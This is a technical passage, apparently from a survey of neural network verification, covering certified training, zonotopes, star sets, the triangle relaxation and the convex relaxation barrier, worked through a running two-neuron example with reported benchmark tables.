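The approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but a verifier has to work with the network it is given. Two networks can compute the same function and still get different interval bounds. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - |x-1|$ on $[0,2]$, whose true range is $[0,1]$. The interval bound is $[-2,2]$ when $f$ is written as $x - 2\max(x-1, 0)$, but $[-1,1]$ when it is written as $\min(x,1) - \max(x-1,0)$.

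Rewriting a trained network into a form that suits intervals is NP-hard in general, as Mirman and colleagues point out based on an earlier result. A proof about the rewritten network would also apply to the original only if someone had shown that the two agree closely enough, which is itself a verification problem. The practical alternative is to train the network for intervals from the start.

### Certified training and its paradox

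Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Robust training tries to reduce the worst loss over a box around each training image. This worst loss is too hard to compute exactly, so adversarial training searches the box for a bad input, whose loss gives a lower bound. Certified training instead computes an upper bound, using the lowest score that the relaxation allows for the correct label and the highest scores it allows for the other labels. Reducing this upper bound makes the network easier to verify.

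Training with a tighter relaxation usually doesn't produce a better network, even though the tighter relaxation gives a more accurate upper bound. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on handwritten digits with five relaxations, then verified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score below summarises how much each relaxation could prove about a normally trained network, across a range of radii.

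| Relaxation | Tightness score (higher is tighter) | Verified accuracy after training, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable neurons only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (CROWN for the last layer only) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The comparison with hBox is the most informative, because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse. Since hBox does worse, the training procedure must be failing to find good weights. They propose two reasons for this failure.

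One is continuity, which matters because training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope does not show where a sudden jump lies ahead. Consider the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) + 1$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$, where $w$ is a weight close to 0. The true minimum is 1. CROWN uses whichever of two lower bounds for the ReLU seems to fit better, so its bound on the output drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ increases past 0. The bounds from hBox also jump when a neuron switches between stable and unstable, but those from IBP and DeepZ do not jump.

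The other is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds contain ratios of polynomials, because the slope of their upper line is $u/(u-l)$, and the degree grows multiplicatively with each layer. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000 by the paper's formula. A loss built from such bounds can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

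IBP is the only one of the five without either problem. This fits the results but does not prove the explanation, and IBP is not always best. On one small network for clothing images, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. A more controlled experiment supports the role of continuity. Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by a smaller amount that jumped up and down. With few jumps, the tighter, discontinuous version trained slightly better, reaching 81.8% against 80.0% for the constant version. With very many jumps, it fell to 57.0%.

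Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, mention the finding that IBP training, unlike training with other relaxations, produces networks with tighter box bounds. IBP training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, because forcing the whole box towards the right answer restricts the network heavily.

### What certified training achieves now

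Current methods soften this restriction by combining the two estimates of the worst loss. MTL-IBP, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the interval upper bound, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

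Ladner and colleagues report results for MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a standard convolutional network reached 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% verified accuracy. The network from the previous section, with 35.49% verified accuracy at 8/255, had 57.19% ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without regard to verification exceed 95% ordinary accuracy on this dataset.

The verified figures come from a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, which it sometimes reached. Intervals helped train the network but did not produce the final proofs. In the original MTL-IBP results, CROWN alone verified 51.35% of images at 2/255, while a complete verifier verified 63.24%. At 8/255 the gap was under one percentage point.

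Progress at the larger radius has been slow. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the older methods as carefully as the new ones, plain IBP reached 35.35% verified accuracy at 8/255, about the same as MTL-IBP's 35.27%, though with lower ordinary accuracy (50.98% against 54.18%). At 2/255, MTL-IBP was clearly ahead, with 64.54% verified accuracy against 55.99%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. Tuning on a held-out part of the training data gave worse results for every method at 2/255.

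### Networks designed for intervals

Another option is to build the network so that intervals fit it. Fingerhut and colleagues did this in October 2026 with mixed-monotone networks. They write the network as a difference, $\Phi = \Phi_+ - \Phi_-$, and allow no negative weights in either part, so that neither output can fall when an input rises. Over a box with lowest corner $\underline{x}$ and highest corner $\overline{x}$, each part is smallest at $\underline{x}$ and largest at $\overline{x}$. The output therefore lies in

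$$\big[\,\Phi_+(\underline{x}) - \Phi_-(\overline{x}),\;\; \Phi_+(\overline{x}) - \Phi_-(\underline{x})\,\big].$$

Evaluating the network at two corners gives this interval, and IBP gives the same one. The training loss adds $\beta$ times the interval's width to the usual prediction error. The table shows the effect of $\beta$ when the network learns a simple function of one variable. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the network predicts, and the last column is the interval's width divided by the width of the range found by sampling.

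| $\beta$ | $R^2$ | Interval width / sampled width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.939 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes nearly all of the interval's excess width without visibly reducing accuracy. Once the interval is tight, a larger penalty can narrow it only by flattening the function, which reduces accuracy.

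The design also reduced accuracy. Mean $R^2$ was at most 0.011 lower than for unconstrained networks, but in the worst case this meant that unexplained variation rose from 0.02% to about 1%. Which method gave tighter bounds depended on the network's depth. With two layers, the mixed-monotone intervals were on average 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes on an ordinary network. With eight layers, the intervals were narrower than the zonotopes, at 1.19 times against 1.38. All the experiments involved predicting numerical quantities, so they do not show whether the design would work for image classification.

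Fingerhut and colleagues also proved that such an interval must be at least as wide as the total size of the output's rises and falls along any path on which no input decreases. In the running example, the path $(-1,-1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ gives $y = 0, 1, 0, 1, 2$, a total change of 4. A mixed-monotone network that computes this $y$ exactly therefore has an interval at least 4 wide on the square, the same width that plain intervals gave and twice the true range.

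## Zonotopes, which keep linear dependence between coordinates

A zonotope describes every neuron by a linear formula in a shared list of unknowns. If two neurons depend on the same unknown, its contributions can cancel when a later layer subtracts one neuron from the other. Affine layers therefore add no conservatism to a zonotope, although they are the only source of conservatism for a box. A zonotope loses precision at the ReLU layers, which a box handles without loss.

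### A centre, generators and shared factors

A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_q$, its generators:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{q} \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

Each factor $\beta_i$ moves the point backward or forward along one generator. In the plane, two generators in different directions make a parallelogram, and three make a hexagon. A box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes. Every zonotope is convex. It is also symmetric about its centre, because reversing the sign of every factor gives the opposite point.

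An affine map $Wx + b$ moves the centre to $Wc + b$ and turns each generator $g_i$ into $Wg_i$. The result is exact. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, meaning every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, is just as simple: add the centres and put the two lists of generators together. The largest value of $a^\top x$ over a zonotope also has a formula,

$$a^\top c + \sum_i |a^\top g_i|,$$

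because each factor can take whichever sign increases the total.

Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give an example of what the shared factors are worth. Suppose a verifier has to prove $y_0 \le y_1$ and has reached

$$y_0 = 3\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 - 2, \qquad y_1 = \beta_1 + 2\beta_2.$$

Taken separately, $y_0$ lies in $[-7, 3]$ and $y_1$ in $[-3, 3]$. These intervals overlap, so they don't prove the property. Subtracting the formulas gives $y_0 - y_1 = 2\beta_1 - 2$, which is never positive, so the property holds. The tool PyRAT adds this subtraction to the network as an extra layer.

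### The ReLU step

Let $z$ be a neuron's value before ReLU, with bounds $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, ReLU leaves the formula for $z$ unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, the output is 0. Both results are exact. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and no single linear formula matches ReLU between $l$ and $u$ because its graph bends at 0.

The usual solution is to enclose the graph between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda$, where $0 \le \lambda \le 1$. The lower line can pass through the bend, as $\lambda z$. The upper line has to clear the graph at both ends, so it must be higher by at least $-\lambda l$ for the left end and $(1-\lambda)u$ for the right end. As $\lambda$ grows, the first number rises and the second falls, so the gap is smallest where they are equal:

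$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

Setting $\mu$ to half the gap, the verifier writes the neuron's output as

$$h = \lambda z + \mu + \mu e, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}, \qquad e \in [-1, 1].$$

The factor $e$ is new, so every unstable neuron adds one generator. Singh, Gehr and colleagues derived this step for the verifier DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) by minimising the area between the lines for each neuron separately. Minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation.

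### Bounds for the running example

In the running example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ already range over $[-1,1]$, so they can serve as factors. Both hidden neurons have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, which gives $\lambda = \mu = 0.5$ and

$$h_1 = 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_2.$$

Adding them cancels $x_2$:

$$y = x_1 + 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2.$$

| Enclosure | Bound on $y$ |
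|---|---|
| Reachable set | $[0, 2]$ |
| Intervals | $[0, 4]$ |
| Zonotope | $[-1, 3]$ |
| Intervals and zonotope together | $[0, 3]$ |

The zonotope's upper bound is tighter than the interval's, but its lower bound is looser. It allows $y = -1$, although a sum of two ReLU outputs can never be negative. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the same tradeoff for a single ReLU, where the parallelogram has a smaller area than the box but contains negative outputs, so neither shape is tighter everywhere.

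Both enclosures contain every true output, so their intersection does too. Boxes take little time to compute, and PyRAT runs them by default alongside any other shape. If another ReLU were applied to $y$, with the zonotope alone that neuron would count as unstable and require another generator, whereas the interval's lower bound of 0 shows that it is stable. However, *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), which builds the box into the ReLU step, reports only "very minor improvements" over DeepZ when the boxes come from interval propagation.

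### Why symmetry suits ReLU badly

The negative values come from the zonotope's symmetry. Over $[l, u]$, the smallest convex set containing the graph of ReLU is a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, whose area is $-ul/2$. The parallelogram between DeepZ's two lines has twice that area, $-ul$. No zonotope containing the graph can have a smaller area, because any centrally symmetric convex set that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area.

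The errors of several neurons can also combine to make a zonotope larger than the interval box. In the example, the true pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ fill a triangle of area 2, the box around it has area 4, and the zonotope is an octagon of area 7. Most of the zonotope's extra area lies where $h_1$ or $h_2$ is negative, which the box excludes. The zonotope still gives the better upper bound on $y$ because it excludes the corner $(2, 2)$, where both neurons would reach their maximum together. A zonotope can therefore be more useful than a smaller box for a particular property.

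### What the generators cost

Passing a zonotope with $q$ generators through an affine layer takes about as much arithmetic as running that layer on $q + 1$ inputs, while a box takes about as much as running it on two. If all the values of a 32 × 32 colour image can vary, the zonotope starts with 3,072 generators, and each unstable neuron adds another.

Larger input sets take longer to verify because they make more neurons unstable. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to verify. At ℓ∞ radius 0.1, it proved 97% of the properties in an average of 5 seconds each. At radius 0.3, it proved 37% and took an average of 17 seconds. The timings in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) imply that DeepZ took only about 1.2 times as long as boxes on one workload of 750,000 queries.

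When the list gets too long, a verifier can replace the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. This is order reduction. The simplest method encloses some of the generators in a box, which discards the dependence they carried. The effect depends heavily on which generators go. In the example, the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ has four generators:

$$\underbrace{(0.5,\, 0.5)}_{x_1}, \quad \underbrace{(0.5,\, -0.5)}_{x_2}, \quad \underbrace{(0.5,\, 0)}_{e_1}, \quad \underbrace{(0,\, 0.5)}_{e_2}.$$

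Boxing the $x_1$ generator together with the two error generators leaves three generators, and the bound on $y$ stays at $[-1, 3]$. Boxing the $x_2$ generator instead also leaves three, but $x_2$ can no longer cancel, so the bound grows to $[-2, 4]$. This is looser than the plain interval bound at the lower end and no tighter at the upper.

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, use this difference to choose. If $M$ is the next linear map, they define the cost of boxing a generator $g$ as

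$$\big\lVert\, |M|\,|g| \,\big\rVert_1 - \lVert M g \rVert_1.$$

Here $M = (1\;\;1)$, so the cost is 0 for the $x_1$ generator and 1 for the $x_2$ generator. For each generator, RAZeR compares this cost with that of absorption, which stretches some of the remaining generators to cover the removed one, and picks the option with the lower cost.

RAZeR produced tighter final sets than the best of four standard methods in almost all of eleven test scenarios with nonlinear dynamical systems, where the verifier has to reduce the zonotope repeatedly. It took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on two families of benchmarks, probably because its predictions of the next map were inaccurate there.

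An earlier comparison in *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) measured the volume that seven reduction methods add and instead found very similar errors. The two results are compatible if the methods differ mainly in how their errors build up over later steps, which RAZeR's cost function is meant to predict. Neither experiment involved verifying a feedforward network, which usually has far fewer steps than a long simulation.

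### Testing whether one zonotope contains another

Checking a zonotope against an output property with flat sides is easy, because the formula for the largest value can be applied to each side in turn. It is much harder to check whether one zonotope lies inside another, because the outer zonotope can have exponentially many sides. Feedforward verification rarely requires this test, but control engineers need it, for example, to show that a system that starts in a set never leaves it.

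Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, proved that the problem is coNP-complete, though solvable in polynomial time if the dimension is fixed. There is a neat reason for the difficulty. For two zonotopes centred at the origin, with generators $g_i$ and $g'_j$, the first lies inside the second exactly when

$$\sum_i |a^\top g_i| - \sum_j |a^\top g'_j| \le 0 \quad \text{for every direction } a.$$

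Since $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, the left side is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input $a$. Checking containment therefore means verifying that this network never gives a positive output. Froese and colleagues used this correspondence to show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the exponent in the running time of any algorithm for this problem has to grow with the dimension.

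Approximate tests are faster. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff note in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) that the most widely used one comes from Sadraddini and Tedrake. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019), by Sadraddini and Tedrake, gives linear conditions that guarantee containment if they hold. If they fail, the inner set may still be contained.

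*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives the best known guarantee for a polynomial-time method. Its randomised algorithm either finds a point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer set, or reports that the inner zonotope would fit if the outer set were enlarged by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{d/\log d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For $d = 100$, that factor is about 4.7, ignoring the constant, which is too loose to establish that the inner zonotope fits in the original outer set.

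Restricting the shape is another way to avoid the problem. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks whose output is the solution of an equation, which a verifier must approximate iteratively. Its CH-Zonotope, which combines a zonotope with a box, makes the containment check at each iteration fast.

### Round input sets and transformers

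An ordinary zonotope represents an ℓ∞ ball exactly but not an ℓ2 ball, which has no flat sides. Enclosing the ball in a box first would add the box's corners. A multi-norm zonotope avoids this by letting one group of factors vary together:

$$x = c + \sum_i \varphi_i a_i + \sum_j \beta_j g_j, \qquad \lVert\varphi\rVert_p \le 1, \quad -1 \le \beta_j \le 1.$$

The factors $\varphi$ represent the input perturbation, and the $\beta_j$ represent the errors from the activation functions. Affine maps remain exact. To find the largest value in a direction when $p = 2$, the verifier takes the ℓ2 norm of the $\varphi$ coefficients and adds the absolute values of the $\beta_j$ coefficients.

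On the disc of radius 1, each hidden neuron in the running example has bounds $\pm\sqrt 2$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu \approx 0.354$. The bound on $y$ becomes $[-1, 2.41]$, compared with $[-1, 3]$ for the square around the disc. The tighter bound proves $y \le 2.5$ on the disc without splitting.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the shape for transformers, the networks behind language models. Transformers are difficult for zonotopes because their attention layers multiply neurons together, and the product of two linear formulas is not linear. The verifier has to enclose these products, as well as the softmax function that turns scores into weights. The paper's tool, DeepT, certified robustness radii that were on average 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. It also proved that some long sentences keep their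 classification no matter which words are replaced with synonyms. Trying every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Depth is still a serious obstacle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment on a synthetic four-layer transformer with only 32 values per layer. Passing a more elaborate kind of zonotope through the network layer by layer, at a radius of 0.005, certified 12.5% of queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Another method certified the failed cases, but it estimated its error term from 30 sampled points and multiplied it by 1.5 for safety. The error between those points could exceed the enlarged estimate, so the result is weaker than a proof.

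### Training with zonotopes

A developer can also use zonotopes for certified training by computing the loss from the output zonotope. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, as training with intervals does. *RNN-Guard* (2023) notes this effect for recurrent networks.

The growing list of generators slows training because the calculation runs for every example at every step. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) used hybrid zonotopes, which pair a zonotope with a box, and trained networks ten times larger than earlier methods of this kind could handle. (The name now also refers to an unrelated shape, a union of zonotopes with constraints.) In the comparison by Jovanović and colleagues, training with DeepZ gave lower verified accuracy than training with plain intervals, even though zonotopes are the tighter shape.

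### Using the output property to shrink the input set

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, with one dimension of the cube for each factor. Koller and colleagues describe it as the cube's shadow. Passing a zonotope through a network changes the map, and each ReLU error adds a dimension to the cube, but the original factors still describe the input. The input set and the output enclosure are therefore shadows of the same cube, so a condition on the output becomes a condition on the factors, and through them a condition on the input.

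In the running example, suppose the verifier has to prove $y \le 2.5$. The first pass gives an upper bound of 3, which is too high. But any input that breaks the property must satisfy

$$x_1 + 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2 > 2.5.$$

The error terms contribute at most 1, so $x_1$ must exceed 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the square, since it has just proved that part safe. On what remains, the hidden neurons have bounds $-0.5$ and $2$, and the ReLU step gives

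$$y = 1.6x_1 + 0.4 + 0.2e_1 + 0.2e_2 \le 2.4.$$

This proves the property in two passes without splitting into cases, whereas intervals needed four strips. Proving the tighter property $y \le 2.1$ takes five passes.

In general, let the unsafe outputs be those with $Ay \le b$, and let the output zonotope have centre $c_y$. Split its generators into a matrix $G_1$, for the factors of the input, and $G_2$, for the errors added since. Every unsafe input then satisfies

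$$A G_1 \beta \;\le\; b - A c_y + |A G_2|\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The last term gives the errors as much room as they could possibly need, which keeps the method sound. Adding these inequalities to the input zonotope makes it a constrained zonotope, and the verifier can then repeat the process or split the set.

Computing exact bounds on a constrained zonotope requires solving linear programs. Koller and colleagues use an approximation that needs only matrix operations, so it runs well on graphics processors. On average over 45 aircraft problems, exact bounds took 823 seconds per problem and the approximation took 1 second, with almost the same number of subproblems (277.0 and 277.6).

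They ran their verifier with and without the refinement on eight benchmarks from the 2024 VNN-COMP contest. The table gives five of them.

| Benchmark | Average subproblems, without → with | Share solved, without → with | Average time, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1,611 → 652 | 99.5% → 99.5% | 0.7 s → 0.8 s |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,402 → 1,529 | 80.8% → 89.2% | 1.6 s → 0.3 s |
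| Image classification (cora) | 3.5 → 1 | 40.0% → 81.1% | 4.9 s → 0.1 s |
| Camera movement (MetaRoom) | 18.8 → 18.5 | 93.0% → 97.0% | 7.6 s → 1.1 s |
| Lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 117.6 → 110.8 | 100% → 100% | 18.7 s → 36.1 s |

The refinement reduced the number of subproblems on every benchmark. It slowed the verifier on three benchmarks, each with two to five inputs, where ordinary splitting already works well.

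Across the eight benchmarks, the refinement settled 168 more instances, of which 155 were counterexamples and only 13 were new proofs. Shrinking the input set towards its possibly unsafe part leaves a smaller region to search, which probably explains why the method helps to find counterexamples. It helped much less with true properties that the zonotope enclosure had been too loose to prove.

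## Polytopes, star sets and linear relaxations

The zonotope in the running example allowed $y = -1$ because a zonotope has to be symmetric. A polytope is any bounded convex set with flat sides, symmetric or not, so one polytope can match the triangle that the pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ fill. If the input set is a polytope, a union of polytopes can describe the reachable set of any ReLU network exactly. But computing with polytopes is slow, and the fastest verifiers keep only a few of the inequalities that define them.

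### Two ways to write a polytope

A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, $Hz \le k$. It is also the convex hull of its vertices, so a list of vertices describes it equally well. The two lists can differ greatly in length. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ inequalities but $2^n$ vertices, so a box around a 32 × 32 colour image has 6,144 inequalities and about $10^{925}$ vertices. The ℓ1 ball has $2n$ vertices and $2^n$ inequalities.

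Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, compare what each form makes difficult.

| Operation | With inequalities | With vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible linear map | easy | easy |
| Map that flattens the set | exponential in the worst case | easy |
| Intersection of two polytopes | easy | NP-hard |
| Minkowski sum | exponential in the worst case | simple for one sum, but the list grows |

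Sources disagree about the last entry. Scott and colleagues call the sum "much simpler" with vertices, while *M-Representation of Polytopes* (2023) rates it as exponential in the dimension. A single sum only requires adding every vertex of one polytope to every vertex of the other, but the number of candidate vertices multiplies with each further sum.

To pass a polytope through a ReLU layer, the verifier has to cut it where a neuron's input changes sign and then flatten the negative piece onto an axis. Cutting is easy when the polytope is described by inequalities, and flattening is easy when it is described by its vertices. Converting between the two descriptions can take exponential time, and Scott and colleagues put the practical limit at about five dimensions.

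### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

The solution is to put the inequalities on the factors instead of on the points. A star set has a centre $c$, a matrix $V$ whose columns play the role of generators, and a list of inequalities on the factors $\alpha$:

$$\Theta = \{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

An affine map $Wx + b$ changes $c$ to $Wc + b$ and $V$ to $WV$ and leaves the inequalities on $\alpha$ unchanged. Restricting the set to points satisfying $Hx \le g$ adds the inequalities $(HV)\alpha \le g - Hc$. To set a coordinate to zero, the verifier replaces the corresponding row of $V$ and entry of $c$ with zeros. All three operations are exact and need only matrix arithmetic. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built a verifier on these operations in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*.

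Control engineers use a close relative, the constrained zonotope. It keeps the factors of an ordinary zonotope, each between $-1$ and $1$, and adds linear equations $A\xi = b$ that they must satisfy. Scott and colleagues proved that every convex polytope is a constrained zonotope and vice versa. For example, the triangle of pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ in the running example is

$$h_1 = 1 + \xi_1, \qquad h_2 = 1 + \xi_2, \qquad \xi_1 + \xi_2 - \xi_3 = -1.$$

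The factor $\xi_3$ keeps $h_1 + h_2$ between 0 and 2, which cuts off the corner $(2,2)$, but it doesn't move the point. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (Kamath, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) uses this representation to calculate in advance the states from which a spacecraft can still reach its landing site.

With this extra flexibility, the zonotope's formula for the largest value in a direction no longer applies. For both shapes, the verifier has to solve a linear program instead, and another to check that the set is not empty.

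### Exact propagation by splitting

With star sets, a verifier can run the whole network on a set without adding any conservatism. In the running example, call the inputs to the two ReLUs $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. After the first affine layer, the star has $c = 0$ and

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the inputs themselves as factors. To apply the first ReLU, the verifier cuts the star in two. The piece with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ stays as it is, and in the piece with $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ the first row of $V$ becomes zero. The second ReLU cuts each piece again. This leaves four stars, one for each triangle of the square, and together they give the exact range $[0, 2]$.

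Because the factors are still the inputs, the method also finds every counterexample. Suppose the property is $y \le 1.5$. In the right-hand triangle, where $y = 2x_1$, the unsafe inputs are exactly those with $x_1 > 0.75$, and the verifier gets this condition directly from the inequalities on the factors.

The number of stars can reach $2^N$ for $N$ neurons, but it is often much smaller in practice. Tran and colleagues found that exact propagation on several processor cores was on average 19 times faster than Reluplex on the aircraft networks. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) optimised the method until it settled four properties on all 45 networks (180 problems), each in under 10 minutes on a laptop. Following one star to the output before starting the next solved about 120 problems within the time limit, while processing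 all stars layer by layer solved about 90. Most of that difference came from unsafe problems, where the search can stop at the first unsafe star.

These networks have only five inputs, which keeps the number of sign patterns manageable. A verifier for image classifiers has to avoid most of the splits.

### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can keep a single polytope by replacing each unstable ReLU with the smallest convex set that contains its graph, which is the triangle from the previous section. Three inequalities describe it:

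$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The first two hold because ReLU returns the larger of $0$ and $z$. The third holds because ReLU is convex, so its graph lies on or below the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three inequalities, and bounding the output becomes a linear program.

In the running example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both neurons, so the upper lines are

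$$h_1 \le 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1, \qquad h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1.$$

Adding the upper inequalities gives $y \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, and the lower inequalities give $y \ge 0$. The triangle bound is $[0, 3]$, the same as the intersection of the interval and zonotope bounds. Its upper bound matches the zonotope's because DeepZ uses the same upper line. Its lower bound is tighter because the triangle's two lower lines follow the graph more closely than the zonotope's one.

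The linear program takes $l$ and $u$ for every neuron as inputs. Solving two more linear programs per neuron, layer by layer, gives the tightest bounds but is too slow for a large network.

### CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN and DeepPoly avoid linear programs by keeping one line below the graph and one above it. The upper line is the triangle's, and the lower line gives the bound $h \ge \alpha z$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Different groups published the two methods, but Baader and colleagues describe them as mathematically identical.

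With one line on each side, the verifier can work backwards from the output by substitution. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each $h$ that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each $h$ that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of that layer's $z$ values, and the affine layer turns it into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats these steps until only the inputs remain:

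$$f(x) \le A x + c.$$

Over a box with centre $\hat x$ and radius $\epsilon$, the right side is at most $A\hat x + \epsilon \sum_j |A_j| + c$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) explains this pass as eliminating variables one at a time from a simplified linear program. The pass is mostly matrix multiplications, so it runs well on graphics processors.

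The bound is valid for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The usual rule picks the slope that leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is 1 if $u > -l$ and 0 if $u < -l$. In the running example $u = -l$, so the rule favors neither slope, but the choice still affects the final bound. Setting $\alpha = 0$ for both neurons gives $y \ge 0$, while $\alpha = 1$ gives only $y \ge 2x_1 \ge -2$. α-CROWN therefore takes extra time to search for the slopes that give the best final bound.

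### The single-neuron barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that many seemingly different methods, including DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, relax each activation function separately, using only the interval $[l, u]$ for its input. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation over that interval, so no such method can give tighter bounds than the linear program built from triangles.

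Another family of verifiers uses the dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Some of these methods apply duality to the original network without relaxing it first, but Salman and colleagues proved that their best possible bound is still the same as the triangle relaxation's.

To find out how much this limit matters, they solved the triangle programs exactly, including those for every hidden neuron, using more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that some perturbation within the radius would misclassify. An attack gives a lower bound on it, and a verifier gives an upper bound.

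| Training method and ℓ∞ radius | Attack: at least | Exact solver with a one-hour limit | Best triangle bound: at most | Fast method: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, using a triangle-based bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, solving the programs exactly improved the fast method's bound by about 10 percentage points but left a gap of more than 40 points between the bound and the attack's result. The third network's gap is small because its training had already made the relaxation fairly accurate. The barrier is therefore mainly a problem for networks not trained with verification in mind.

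### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of one number. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still relax one neuron at a time, but as a function of all the neuron's inputs. In the running example, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ can never exceed $x_2 + 1$, because $x_1$ is at most 1 and $x_2 + 1$ is never negative. In the same way, $h_2$ can never exceed $1 - x_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives

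$$y \le (x_2 + 1) + (1 - x_2) = 2,$$

which is the exact upper bound.

The complete relaxation can need up to about $5 \times 10^{30}$ inequalities for a neuron with 100 inputs. A verifier can find, in linear time, the inequality that a given point violates most, so it adds only those it needs. The fast version of this method, which also uses backward substitution, certified more than the full triangle program did.

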